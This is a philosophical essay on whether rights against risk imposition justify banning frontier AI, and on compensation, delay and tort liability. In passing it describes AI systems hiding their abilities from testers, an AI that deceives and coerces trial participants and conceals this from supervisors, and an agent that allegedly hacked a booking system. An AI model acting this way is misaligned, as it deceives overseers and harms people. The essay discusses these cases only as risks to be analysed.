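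By this standard, a risk of death of a few percent from frontier AI would need an enormous justification, and perhaps nothing would be enough. But McCarthy gives no figures, and on this account benefits to some people can justify risks to others, which Nozick's side constraints rule out. The account does help support the second half of the argument's conclusion, that others may forbid the development. McCarthy thinks people may use proportionate force to stop others from infringing rights impermissibly, and that governments may punish such infringements. Nobody may use force against the tiny risk from a neighbour's gas stove, because imposing that risk is permissible.

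McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, argued that the rights view cannot handle risk, because it tests each action against the claims of individuals. McCarthy adapts one of McKerlie's examples. A man could dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. Each person downstream has a weaker complaint than the neighbour. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person, while dumping it in the pond will almost certainly kill nobody. McCarthy replies that a million small infringements can combine into a strong objection, but admits that there is no complete theory of how to combine them. Adding up infringements in this way also looks rather like adding up harms.

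McKerlie's problem doesn't arise for extinction. If a system has a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 1 in 20 chance of death. Each person's complaint is as strong as if the developer had endangered them alone, and it doesn't need to be combined with anyone else's.

### Toasters and revolvers

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, objects that McCarthy's account makes rights too easy to outweigh. Using a toaster carries perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If imposing that risk infringes the neighbour's right, a mere desire for toast can outweigh a right.

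McCarthy also has trouble explaining why a Sunday drive is permissible while Russian roulette with a million chambers is not, if both bring the same pleasure and carry the same risk. McCarthy suggests that the person with the gun intends to impose the risk, while the driver only foresees it. In Smith's counterexample, a man with a broken toaster will get a slice of toast from someone else if he plays the game on his neighbour. The man only wants toast, but what he does is hardly any better.

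Smith's own proposal is that people have a right against acts that could quite normally harm them, even if the harm is very improbable. If a man's toaster caused a fatal fire, people would look for a special explanation, asking whether the wiring was faulty, what caught fire and why he failed to raise the alarm. If the revolver fired, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. This test does not depend on probability, so it is the sort of line Nozick was hoping for.

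Smith's test seems to permit driving, because a fatal crash usually has some special cause, such as ice, drink or failed brakes. Whether it permits developing frontier AI depends on why a catastrophe would happen. Häggström argues that very capable systems may develop goals that conflict with human welfare unless developers prevent this. If so, a catastrophe would need no more explanation than the revolver going off. If developers could reliably control their systems' goals, a catastrophe would need a special explanation, as the toaster fire does. Häggström cites systems that misbehaved seriously despite their developers' efforts, which makes the revolver the closer comparison.

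By Smith's test alone, Russian roulette with a trillion chambers would be as wrong as with six. Smith accepts that probability matters too, and that people could have rights against risks that are high by either measure.

### Is cost–benefit analysis the only workable standard?

Barbara Fried doubts that rights theorists can draw the line without cost–benefit analysis. If an act is wrong whenever repeating it enough times would almost certainly kill someone, governments would have to stop vaccinating people and building bridges. If it is wrong only when a death is certain or the victim is known in advance, almost every useful but risky activity is permissible.

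Many rights theorists seek a middle course by requiring "reasonable" precautions or forbidding "undue" risks. She argues that when they explain these words, they generally end up comparing risks with benefits. One of her examples is the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who says that whether a risk is undue depends on the good to be attained and on the likelihood and size of the harm. He adds that it is absolutely wrong to go against the result of this weighing. She replies that any supporter of cost–benefit analysis could accept such a right. McCarthy's account is also open to her criticism. She accepts that cost–benefit analysis has serious faults, but tells its critics that "you cannot beat a bad candidate with no candidate".

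Her argument is strongest for activities that people repeat many times. A speed limit applies to millions of journeys, so some people will die whatever the limit is, and it is hard to see how a government could choose one without counting deaths. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why this reasoning is weaker for rare disasters. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because random variation averages out over many accidents.

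Someone might face a one-time choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first option has half as many expected deaths, but luck cannot average out over a series of similar choices if the choice is made only once. Grouping many different decisions together helps with moderate disasters, but Hansson thinks that even a policy covering every human decision could not average out the effects of a nuclear war. The same is surely true of extinction from AI.

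Supporters of cost–benefit analysis can't defend using it for extinction on the grounds that it saves the most lives in the long run, which is the main reason it is so persuasive for roads. It may have other justifications, so this does not show that it is wrong for extinction.

### Risks that people exchange

Charles Fried also suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Nozick describes this as a trade in which each person accepts some danger from others in return for the freedom to pursue their own goals. Driving is a fair trade for most adults, who both impose the risk and bear it. Nozick points out that it is less fair to children, because a child who dies in a road accident never receives the benefits that adults get from driving. The fact that those adults once faced the same danger does little to make up for this.

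Frontier AI fails the test because its developers, although they would die in an extinction too, share the danger with other people without trading risks with them. A farmer in Kenya, for example, does not get a matching right to endanger the staff of OpenAI.

People can trade small risks of individual deaths, but they cannot all have the right to risk extinction. Suppose each of the world's 8.2 billion people once took an independent one-in-a-billion chance of killing a single stranger. About eight people would die. If each instead took the same independent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only about a 0.03% chance of surviving.

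A strict requirement of reciprocity would also forbid a lot of ordinary industry, because most people who live near a mine don't own one. Hansson proposes a broader kind of exchange. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. If a greater benefit to anyone could override it, people could exploit whoever bore the risk. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, nearly all driving would have to stop, because most journeys don't benefit the people they endanger.

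Hansson's solution is to let people exchange different risks and benefits. A woman may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, while buying goods from a distant factory that endangers someone else. He concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Without the equity requirement, the rule would permit a society in which a lower class did all the dangerous work and lived only slightly better than it would outside society.

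Driving can pass Hansson's test because even people without cars benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Driving would fail if one group suffered most of the accidents and received few of the benefits.

Frontier AI might pass if its benefits were large enough and everyone had a fair share of them. Decker believes everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but people differ in how much they would risk for a longer life. Frontier AI fails because its risk is several percent and nobody has guaranteed the farmer in Kenya a share of whatever AI produces.

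The test's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how much to include in a "system". A developer could argue that AI is part of modern technology, which as a whole benefits almost everyone. By that reasoning almost anything would pass. But Hansson, who calls his proposal preliminary, requires a reason for exposing each particular person to a risk, rather than a general defence of the risk. A developer would therefore have to explain to the farmer why AI in particular was worth the danger to him.

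### Safety standards in American law

Some American laws already require more precaution than cost–benefit analysis would. Gregory Keating cites them in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* to counter the claim that cost–benefit analysis is the only workable standard.

A safe-level standard requires people to remove every significant risk of serious injury, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, allows pesticide residue on food only if there is reasonable certainty that it will do no harm, with an extra margin of safety for infants and children. A feasibility standard requires people to reduce significant risks as far as they can without destroying the activity that causes them. The Clean Air Act takes this approach to hazardous pollutants. Cost–benefit analysis requires precautions only until an extra dollar spent on them would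 prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm.

Keating thinks that avoiding serious injury should take priority over providing benefits. Injury and death take away abilities that people need whatever their goals, while the value of most benefits depends on what each person wants. It also matters whether money can repair the harm. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a shipowner saved his vessel from a storm by keeping it tied to someone else's dock, and the court made him pay for the damage. The payment made the outcome fair to the dock's owner, but Keating thinks fairness about deadly risks has to be secured beforehand, through rules that can be justified to the people in danger.

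Applied strictly, the three standards give these results:

| Standard | Driving | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe level | Forbidden, because a significant risk of death remains | Forbidden until developers can show with reasonable certainty that it will do no harm |
| Feasibility | Allowed with every precaution that leaves driving practical | Allowed with every precaution that the industry can survive |
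| Cost–benefit | Allowed with precautions worth their cost | Allowed or forbidden depending on the total risks and benefits |

The safe-level standard forbids both AI and driving, and the feasibility standard allows both. To forbid only AI, we need a reason to apply the safe-level standard to AI and the feasibility standard to cars. Keating notes that American law uses the safe-level standard mainly for air, food and water, and the feasibility standard mainly for workplaces. People can change jobs more easily than they can avoid air, food and water, and nobody can opt out of extinction. But pedestrians can't easily avoid traffic either, and the Clean Air Act uses a feasibility standard for some of the air that everyone breathes.

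A better reason is that the feasibility standard assumes the activity should continue. That assumption is sensible for roads, which people need to reach jobs and hospitals. Keating thinks that only gains comparable in value to what people could lose can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. A cure for cancer might qualify, but a developer would still have to show that safer, more specialised systems could not provide it.

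### The Trinity test

Physicists faced a similar question before they exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945. In 1942 Edward Teller had asked whether the heat of such a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread and burn up the entire atmosphere. Hans Bethe's early calculations suggested that this would not happen.

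Emil Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist then studied the problem in more detail. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, so the reaction should die out. But as Häggström points out, they ended their report by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. The report is imperfect evidence of how uncertain they were, because it dates from 1946, the year after the test.

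The claim that Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, set a limit on the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with him. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. One reason to doubt this is that Compton set a stricter condition in his 1956 memoir, that nobody should build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe also later insisted that ignition was impossible, not just improbable, which is hard to reconcile with a calculated risk of nearly three in a million.

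Even if Buck's figure is accurate, it is a poor guide to what is permissible. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. That total makes the limit look reckless, but it looks modest when we consider each person's risk, which was no greater than that of three of McCarthy's Sunday drives. A 5% risk from AI would be nearly 17,000 times greater and would look reckless by either measure.

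Häggström compares the Trinity test with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. The company released the model even though it also wrote that the risks needed further research.

AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists in one respect, because they have no comparable calculation from known laws of nature and rely largely on testing. Häggström argues that no amount of testing can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a sufficiently capable system might hide its abilities from the testers.

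The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. But AI companies keep releasing new systems, and Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A limit therefore has to cover the whole course of development.

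### What separates frontier AI from driving

The clearest difference is the size of the risk to each person. Hansson reports that the most common proposed thresholds for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that it is hard to find one above 1 in 10,000. A 5% chance of death is 500 times even that highest figure, and is equivalent to Russian roulette with one bullet in twenty chambers. Forcing someone to play that game crosses Nozick's line, even if we don't know exactly where the line is.

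This also answers Decker, because people can care about how likely they are to die without adding up benefits and harms across everyone. In Hansson's example, a factory could stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Releasing the gas has about ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 for sending the repairman. Hansson thinks someone could still rationally refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

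However, the size of the risk distinguishes AI from driving only while the chance of extinction is high. If developers reduced that chance to one in a million, each person would be in no more danger than the man beside the road on a Sunday. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths would still be an objection, but only for someone willing to add up the risks to everyone.

AI developers can't justify endangering people as drivers can, by pointing out that everyone gets the same freedom. This lack of reciprocity does not depend on the size of the risk or on any total. But a chemical plant that imposes a tiny risk on its neighbours doesn't offer them a matching freedom either, and few people think it must close for that reason. Lack of reciprocity makes a large risk harder to justify but does not seem enough to forbid a very small one.

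It is less clear why it matters that everyone would die together. If 8.2 billion people faced independent 5% risks, about 410 million of them would die. A 5% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, though most likely nobody would die. People who consider extinction worse usually point to the loss of humanity's future, which is an appeal to total consequences. But part of the difference matters to each person individually. A woman who dies in a car crash can expect her children and friends to live on, and she may care about that more than about her own survival. Extinction would kill them too, so it would harm her more than an ordinary death.

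Irreversibility also matters to people alive today, because they would lose the chance to change their minds. If road deaths rise, voters can demand lower speed limits, safer cars or even a ban on driving. After extinction or permanent disempowerment, nobody could withdraw from an arrangement that most people had never accepted.

Premise 4 can therefore be defended without cost–benefit analysis as long as the risk to each person is about a few percent, as many estimates suggest. If the risk fell to one in a million, the lack of reciprocity and the impossibility of recovery would still count against frontier AI, but they would probably not justify prohibiting it unless we also counted total expected deaths.

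## What is owed to those who lose by a prohibition

Even a justified ban on frontier AI would make some people worse off. Companies would lose profits, employees would lose jobs, and some patients might die of diseases that AI would have cured. Nozick thinks people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. If they owed too much, they might be unable to afford a ban they were otherwise entitled to impose.

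### The Principle of Compensation

Nozick's main example is a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can know this in advance. If others forbid him to drive in a society that depends on cars, he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur so that they can be safer, and Nozick thinks they should compensate him.

Nozick thinks some risky activities may be prohibited without compensating the people who wanted to do them. If a man wants to play Russian roulette on you, you may stop him in self-defence without paying him anything. People who live near a factory may forbid a very dangerous manufacturing process without paying the manufacturer for the lost profits.

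Nozick first tries to separate these cases by whether the activity is normal. Almost everyone drives, whereas hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on strangers. But almost any act is normal under some description. Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and the manufacturer's process as a dangerous way of earning a living.

Nozick's Principle of Compensation requires those who ban merely risky acts to compensate the people whom the ban disadvantages. He measures disadvantage against the normal situation. The ban disadvantages the man with epilepsy because he can no longer get around as most people do. Suppose the manufacturer must switch to a safer process that earns $3 million a year instead of $10 million. The ban makes the manufacturer poorer but does not disadvantage it in Nozick's sense, because most people already earn their living without endangering their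 neighbours.

This payment can be much smaller than full compensation. Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, supposes that driving is worth $13,000 a year to a normal person and that owning a car costs $8,000. The man with epilepsy no longer has to buy or run a car, so the others owe him only $5,000.

The payment also doesn't depend on how much he loved driving. Handfield argues in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that Nozick must be measuring disadvantage objectively. Some people might love hunting down those who have wronged them, but if others forbid private justice, Nozick requires only that they get affordable protection in return. Full compensation would depend on the victim's own preferences. The difference makes sense if losing the freedom to endanger others gives someone a weaker complaint than suffering an injury does, but Nozick admits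 that he has no theory of disadvantage to settle difficult cases.

Roark doubts that compensation can make such bans permissible. Suppose geneticists calculate that Luke has a better than 90% chance of seriously violating someone's rights. Roark thinks that taking away Luke's freedom would wrong him whatever he received in return. But Roark would let people stop an intrinsically dangerous act, such as Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun, without paying compensation. On this view, people may either stop frontier AI without compensation or not stop it at all. Nozick replies to this kind of objection that a right to forbid something may depend on compensating the people affected.

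### Do AI developers resemble the manufacturer?

A ban on frontier development might take away an AI company's most profitable business, but the company could still sell its existing systems, build specialised ones or enter another industry. Most companies have never been able to build frontier AI, so losing the option would not leave a developer worse off than is normal for a company. By Nozick's test, the public would owe it nothing for lost profits, however large.

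Investors could put their money elsewhere, and most AI researchers could find other work. Researchers who had dreamed of building superintelligence since childhood would be in the same position as Handfield's avengers. But Nozick allows that people should perhaps receive compensation if a dangerous process is their only way to earn a living. A technician in a remote town where a data centre is the only large employer might be entitled to her wages until she finds another job, but not to the fortune she hoped to make from company shares.

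A country that relied on taxes from AI companies would have no claim of its own, because Nozick recognises only the rights of individuals. Its technicians might have claims, but a teacher paid from those taxes probably would not. The principle compensates people for what a ban stops them from doing, and this ban would not stop anyone from teaching.

The best argument for compensating developers is that computing research is a normal activity. Millions of people write software, and training a frontier model could be a more dangerous way of doing so, as driving with epilepsy is a more dangerous way of driving. But a frontier researcher could still write other software after the ban, whereas a man barred from driving because of his epilepsy cannot drive at all. The case for compensation is stronger under a broad ban. If governments restricted powerful chips so tightly that a hospital could not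 train a system to read X-rays, its researchers would have a good claim to compensation, because they would lose an ordinary tool over a danger they had not created.

Developers could also argue that governments invited them to invest. Suppose a government offered a company tax relief to build a data centre and promised that the company could train frontier models there. If the government then banned the training, the company could reasonably ask to be repaid what it had spent relying on the promise. But its claim would be against that government for breaking its word, and the other people the ban protects would owe it nothing. The promise also couldn't have made the project permissible. On Nozick's view, a protective agency has only the powers that individuals transfer to it, so a government could not give a company permission to endanger a farmer in Kenya.

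### Charging the public to stop

A developer might offer to stop in return for a large payment. If the public would pay $10 trillion to avoid the risk, why shouldn't the developer ask for most of that sum, just as the factory's neighbour could bargain for more than the shed was worth?

Nozick answers by distinguishing productive from unproductive exchange. Buying bread is productive because you end up better off than if the baker had never existed, but paying a gangster not to burn down your shop is unproductive, since it gets you only what you would have had without him. Nozick thinks the seller in an unproductive exchange may charge at most for what he gives up, with no share of the buyer's gain.

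Whether someone deserves compensation also depends on their motives. Suppose your neighbour wants to put up a hideous building and has a right to. You can fairly pay him not to build it, and Nozick counts this exchange as productive. If he drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to drop them, the exchange is unproductive. Similarly, an AI company that announced a dangerous project only to get paid for cancelling it would deserve no compensation.

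Real developers want to build their systems for other reasons, so they are more like another of Nozick's characters, a writer who discovers someone's secret while researching a book. The writer may charge for leaving it out, but only as much as the book would lose in royalties. By analogy, a developer might ask for its lost profits. But the writer has a right to publish the secret, whereas the developer, if the argument so far is correct, has no right to impose the risk. Nozick holds that people who gain only a lower chance of someone crossing their boundaries owe that person compensation only for any disadvantage, which again excludes lost profits.

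A developer isn't entitled to payment for not endangering its customers, even if it also sells them useful products. It could object that the public benefits from its existence because of those products, but customers already pay for them.

### Patients who would have gained

A woman with incurable cancer has a more serious complaint than any investor. If a ban delays a cure by five years, she may die because of it.

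A patient whom the banned AI might have helped cure seems to have no claim under Nozick's theory. The rights in his theory are negative, so nobody has a duty to invent a cure for her. A ban takes nothing from her body or property, and the Principle of Compensation doesn't cover her because it applies to people whom a ban stops from acting.

However, a ban not only withholds help but also stops others from giving it. Suppose a stranger is bringing bread to a starving man and you block the road. You had no duty to feed the man, but you seem to have wronged him by forcibly stopping someone who would have. A government that bans AI development might wrong the patient in the same way, by using force against a company that was willing to sell her a cure.

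The defender of a ban can reply that it matters how the help would arrive. If the stranger could reach the starving man only by driving through a crowd, you would wrong nobody by blocking the road. The patient may accept a risk of death for herself in exchange for a cure, but not for her neighbours. If the developer has no right to endanger them, the patient has no right to a cure that depends on doing so.

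The defender of a ban needs this reply to succeed, because if a ban did violate the patient's rights, it would cause a death that nobody could compensate, and the argument against frontier AI would also count against the ban. The reply also works only for a narrow ban. It would not justify stopping a company from using a safe, specialised system to design cancer drugs, since that ban would not protect anyone from danger.

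### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay could deprive existing people of many years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

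(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33.3%.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk over time, while people continue to die of other causes. The table gives some of the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that maximise life expectancy. The rates of risk reduction are proportional to the remaining risk, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is 18% after one year.

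| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

It follows from Bostrom's equations that, unless the risk is already lower, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

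(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it has fallen to about 19%.

But 2.5% is much too high for the next few years, because most people alive today are not yet old. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. At that rate, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, and the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years rather than months. A 5% risk that fell by 10% a year would still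 not justify any delay.

The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

In more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up once a superintelligence existed, because researchers could study the actual system. In these models, the best plan is often to build it quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. A ban on frontier development would rule out this plan. However, the plan assumes that people could safely keep and study an unreleased superintelligence, which might hide its abilities from them.

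In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon has to ask the patient, and Häggström thinks developers should get consent from at least a solid majority of humanity. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate regardless of the patient's wishes. People may want their children to be happy or the world to continue, and a count of life-years leaves out much of this. Another reader pointed out that a failed launch might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

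Bostrom replied that the paper examines only the interests of existing people, and that considering their interests might be one part of a more plausible overall view. The paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

For a follower of Nozick, the deeper problem is that the calculation ignores the difference between one person and another. Bostrom notes that the probability of disaster could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple calculation therefore treats a 90% chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 90% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a dangerous technology advance, but that difference concerns what people may do to one another, which life expectancy doesn't measure.

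### A short ban or a paid one

Developers' claims to compensation are a weak reason not to impose a ban. Nozick expects the duty to compensate to prevent unjustified bans, because people who gain little safety won't be willing to pay for it. But if a ban put a million people out of work and each received $200,000, the total would be $200 billion. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth $82 trillion to the people it protected, even if we value a life at only $1 million.

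The patients' complaint is a better reason to limit a ban, even if the ban doesn't violate their rights. Millions more people may die with each year of delay, so those who impose a ban should end it once the risk is low enough, and should not impose one if the risk is already tiny. They also need to use the time for safety research, because waiting achieves nothing in Bostrom's basic model if the risk never falls. In that case, launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching, even at a risk of 95%. Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent if people find a reason to postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

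People who want a longer ban could help patients by paying for medical research that doesn't need frontier AI. One reader criticised Bostrom for treating such research as a side issue, and Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. In the paper's example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. They would be less likely to die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today.

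## Liability for harm and its limits

A liability rule could avoid most of the drawbacks of a ban, because developers could keep working as long as they paid for the harm they caused. It is also the closest thing in existing law to Nozick's idea of crossing a boundary and paying compensation afterwards. Damages cannot compensate anyone for extinction, but the prospect of paying them can discourage people from taking risks. If liability made developers careful enough, the risk from AI might fall to the level of ordinary risks, and premise 4 would no longer hold.

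### How damages deter

Suppose a factory's furnace has a 10% chance each year of burning down the neighbour's $4,000 shed, and a spark guard that costs $200 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The owner has no financial reason to buy the guard unless they have to pay for the shed. If they do, the guard reduces their expected payments from $400 a year to $80, which saves more than the guard costs.

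In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to AI. The danger from frontier systems is what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal between a company and its customers. Damages move that cost back to the company. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he wants developers to be as cautious as someone who owned the world and would lose all its value by destroying it.

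Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Both rules give the factory's owner a reason to buy the spark guard, as long as a court would consider it a reasonable precaution. They differ over who bears the remaining 2% risk. Suppose the furnace earns $250 a year. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays for the guard, keeps $50 and leaves the neighbour with an expected loss of $80. Under strict liability, the owner would expect to lose $30 a year and shut the furnace down.

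Negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, not building the system doesn't count as one under current American law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Under a negligence rule, that customer would have to show what the developer should have done differently, which might require an expert in machine learning. Under strict liability, the customer would only have to show that the agent caused the loss.

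American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems. A negligence rule rewards companies only for adopting established safety practices, whereas strict liability also gives them a reason to invent better ones.

### The judgment-proof problem

Damages become less effective once they exceed what the injurer can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance could not cover the damages it might owe.

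Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its expected bill is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If a precaution costing $200 million would remove the risk completely, the firm would save money by skipping it.

Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for covering the whole trillion dollars would be $10 billion, while the firm's own expected loss is only $100 million.

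Strict liability can give a firm less reason to take precautions than a negligence rule does. For example, under strict liability, a firm that expects to pay $100 million in damages won't spend $60 million on a precaution that halves the risk, because the precaution saves it only $50 million. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, the firm will take it, because doing so frees it from the entire $100 million. But a negligence rule works this way only if the court knows which precaution to require, and nobody knows which precautions would be enough for frontier AI.

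A firm can expect to pay no damages for causing human extinction, however rich it is. Weil groups extinction with other "practically non-compensable" harms, including disasters that stop the courts from working and disasters whose damages are too large to pay. If an AI system killed a million people, most of the damages would go unpaid even though courts would still function and surviving relatives could sue.

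### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Since nobody can collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil proposes collecting them after smaller accidents that could easily have turned into one. A developer would be strictly liable for the accident and would also owe punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. The law would require developers to carry enough insurance for these awards to deter them.

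Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim therefore receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

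This award makes the developer bear the full risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge in full, the court has to divide by the probability of the near miss. A simplified formula for the punitive award *A* is

*A* = *w* × *p* × *L* / *q*.

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause and *q* is the probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the steps that prevent the near miss would also prevent the catastrophe. If a chatbot libels a politician, the developer can fix the fault with a filter on names, which does nothing to stop a system from seizing power, so *w* is close to 0. In the clinical trial, the best remedy is a system that doesn't deceive its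 supervisors, so *w* is close to 1.

Suppose a system has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, the loss is $8,000 trillion and the expected loss is $8 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100 and *w* is 1, the award has to be $800 billion for the developer's expected bill to match the expected loss. If *w* is one half, the award falls to $400 billion.

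Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk before anything went wrong. Weil proposes that the required coverage increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy the system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors supplied enough spare capital. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. In effect, it prohibits deployment until a company shows that it can pay.

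### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson made a simpler proposal in 2023, which he called "foom liability". "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI system's abilities. Hanson thinks this is unlikely but sees a case for cheap precautions against it. When an AI system harms someone, its owner would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>.

*H* is the harm. Legislators would choose the fixed amount *M* and the multiplier *F*, which is greater than 1. *N* is how many of these eight warning signs contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

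Suppose *M* and *H* are each $1 million and *F* is 3. The owner owes $2 million with no warning signs, $162 million with four, and about $13 billion with all eight.

A jury can count warning signs much more easily than it can estimate the probability of extinction. Developers would also know in advance which features the law penalised, and could avoid them. However, the resulting multiplier need not reflect the size of the risk. The owners of two systems with the same four features would face the same multiplier even if one system were a thousand times more likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil's formula is meant to produce the correct amount but requires numbers that nobody has. Hanson's does not require those numbers, but legislators would have to choose *F* without them.

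### If near misses are rare

Both proposals depend on a smaller accident coming first. Weil accepts that they would not work well if developers expected few such accidents. In principle, larger awards could make up for rarer accidents, but developers cannot pay unlimited awards. In the table, the system again has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, and its developer is worth $1 trillion.

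| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Developer's expected bill | Share of the $8 billion expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $80 billion | $8 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | $800 billion | $8 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | $1 billion | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $80 trillion | $100 million | 1.25% |

An award of $80 trillion is more than any developer is worth, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Insurance doesn't solve it, because an insurer that could pay no more than the developer would charge only for the part of the award it might have to pay.

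The problem is much worse for the risks in premise 3. Even if a near miss were certain, a developer worth $1 trillion could not cover the expected loss from a risk of extinction above 1 in 8,000. A 5% risk is 400 times that limit. Near-miss damages can therefore cover the full expected loss only for risks about as small as those people commonly tolerate anyway. Hansson found hardly any proposed threshold for concern above 1 in 10,000.

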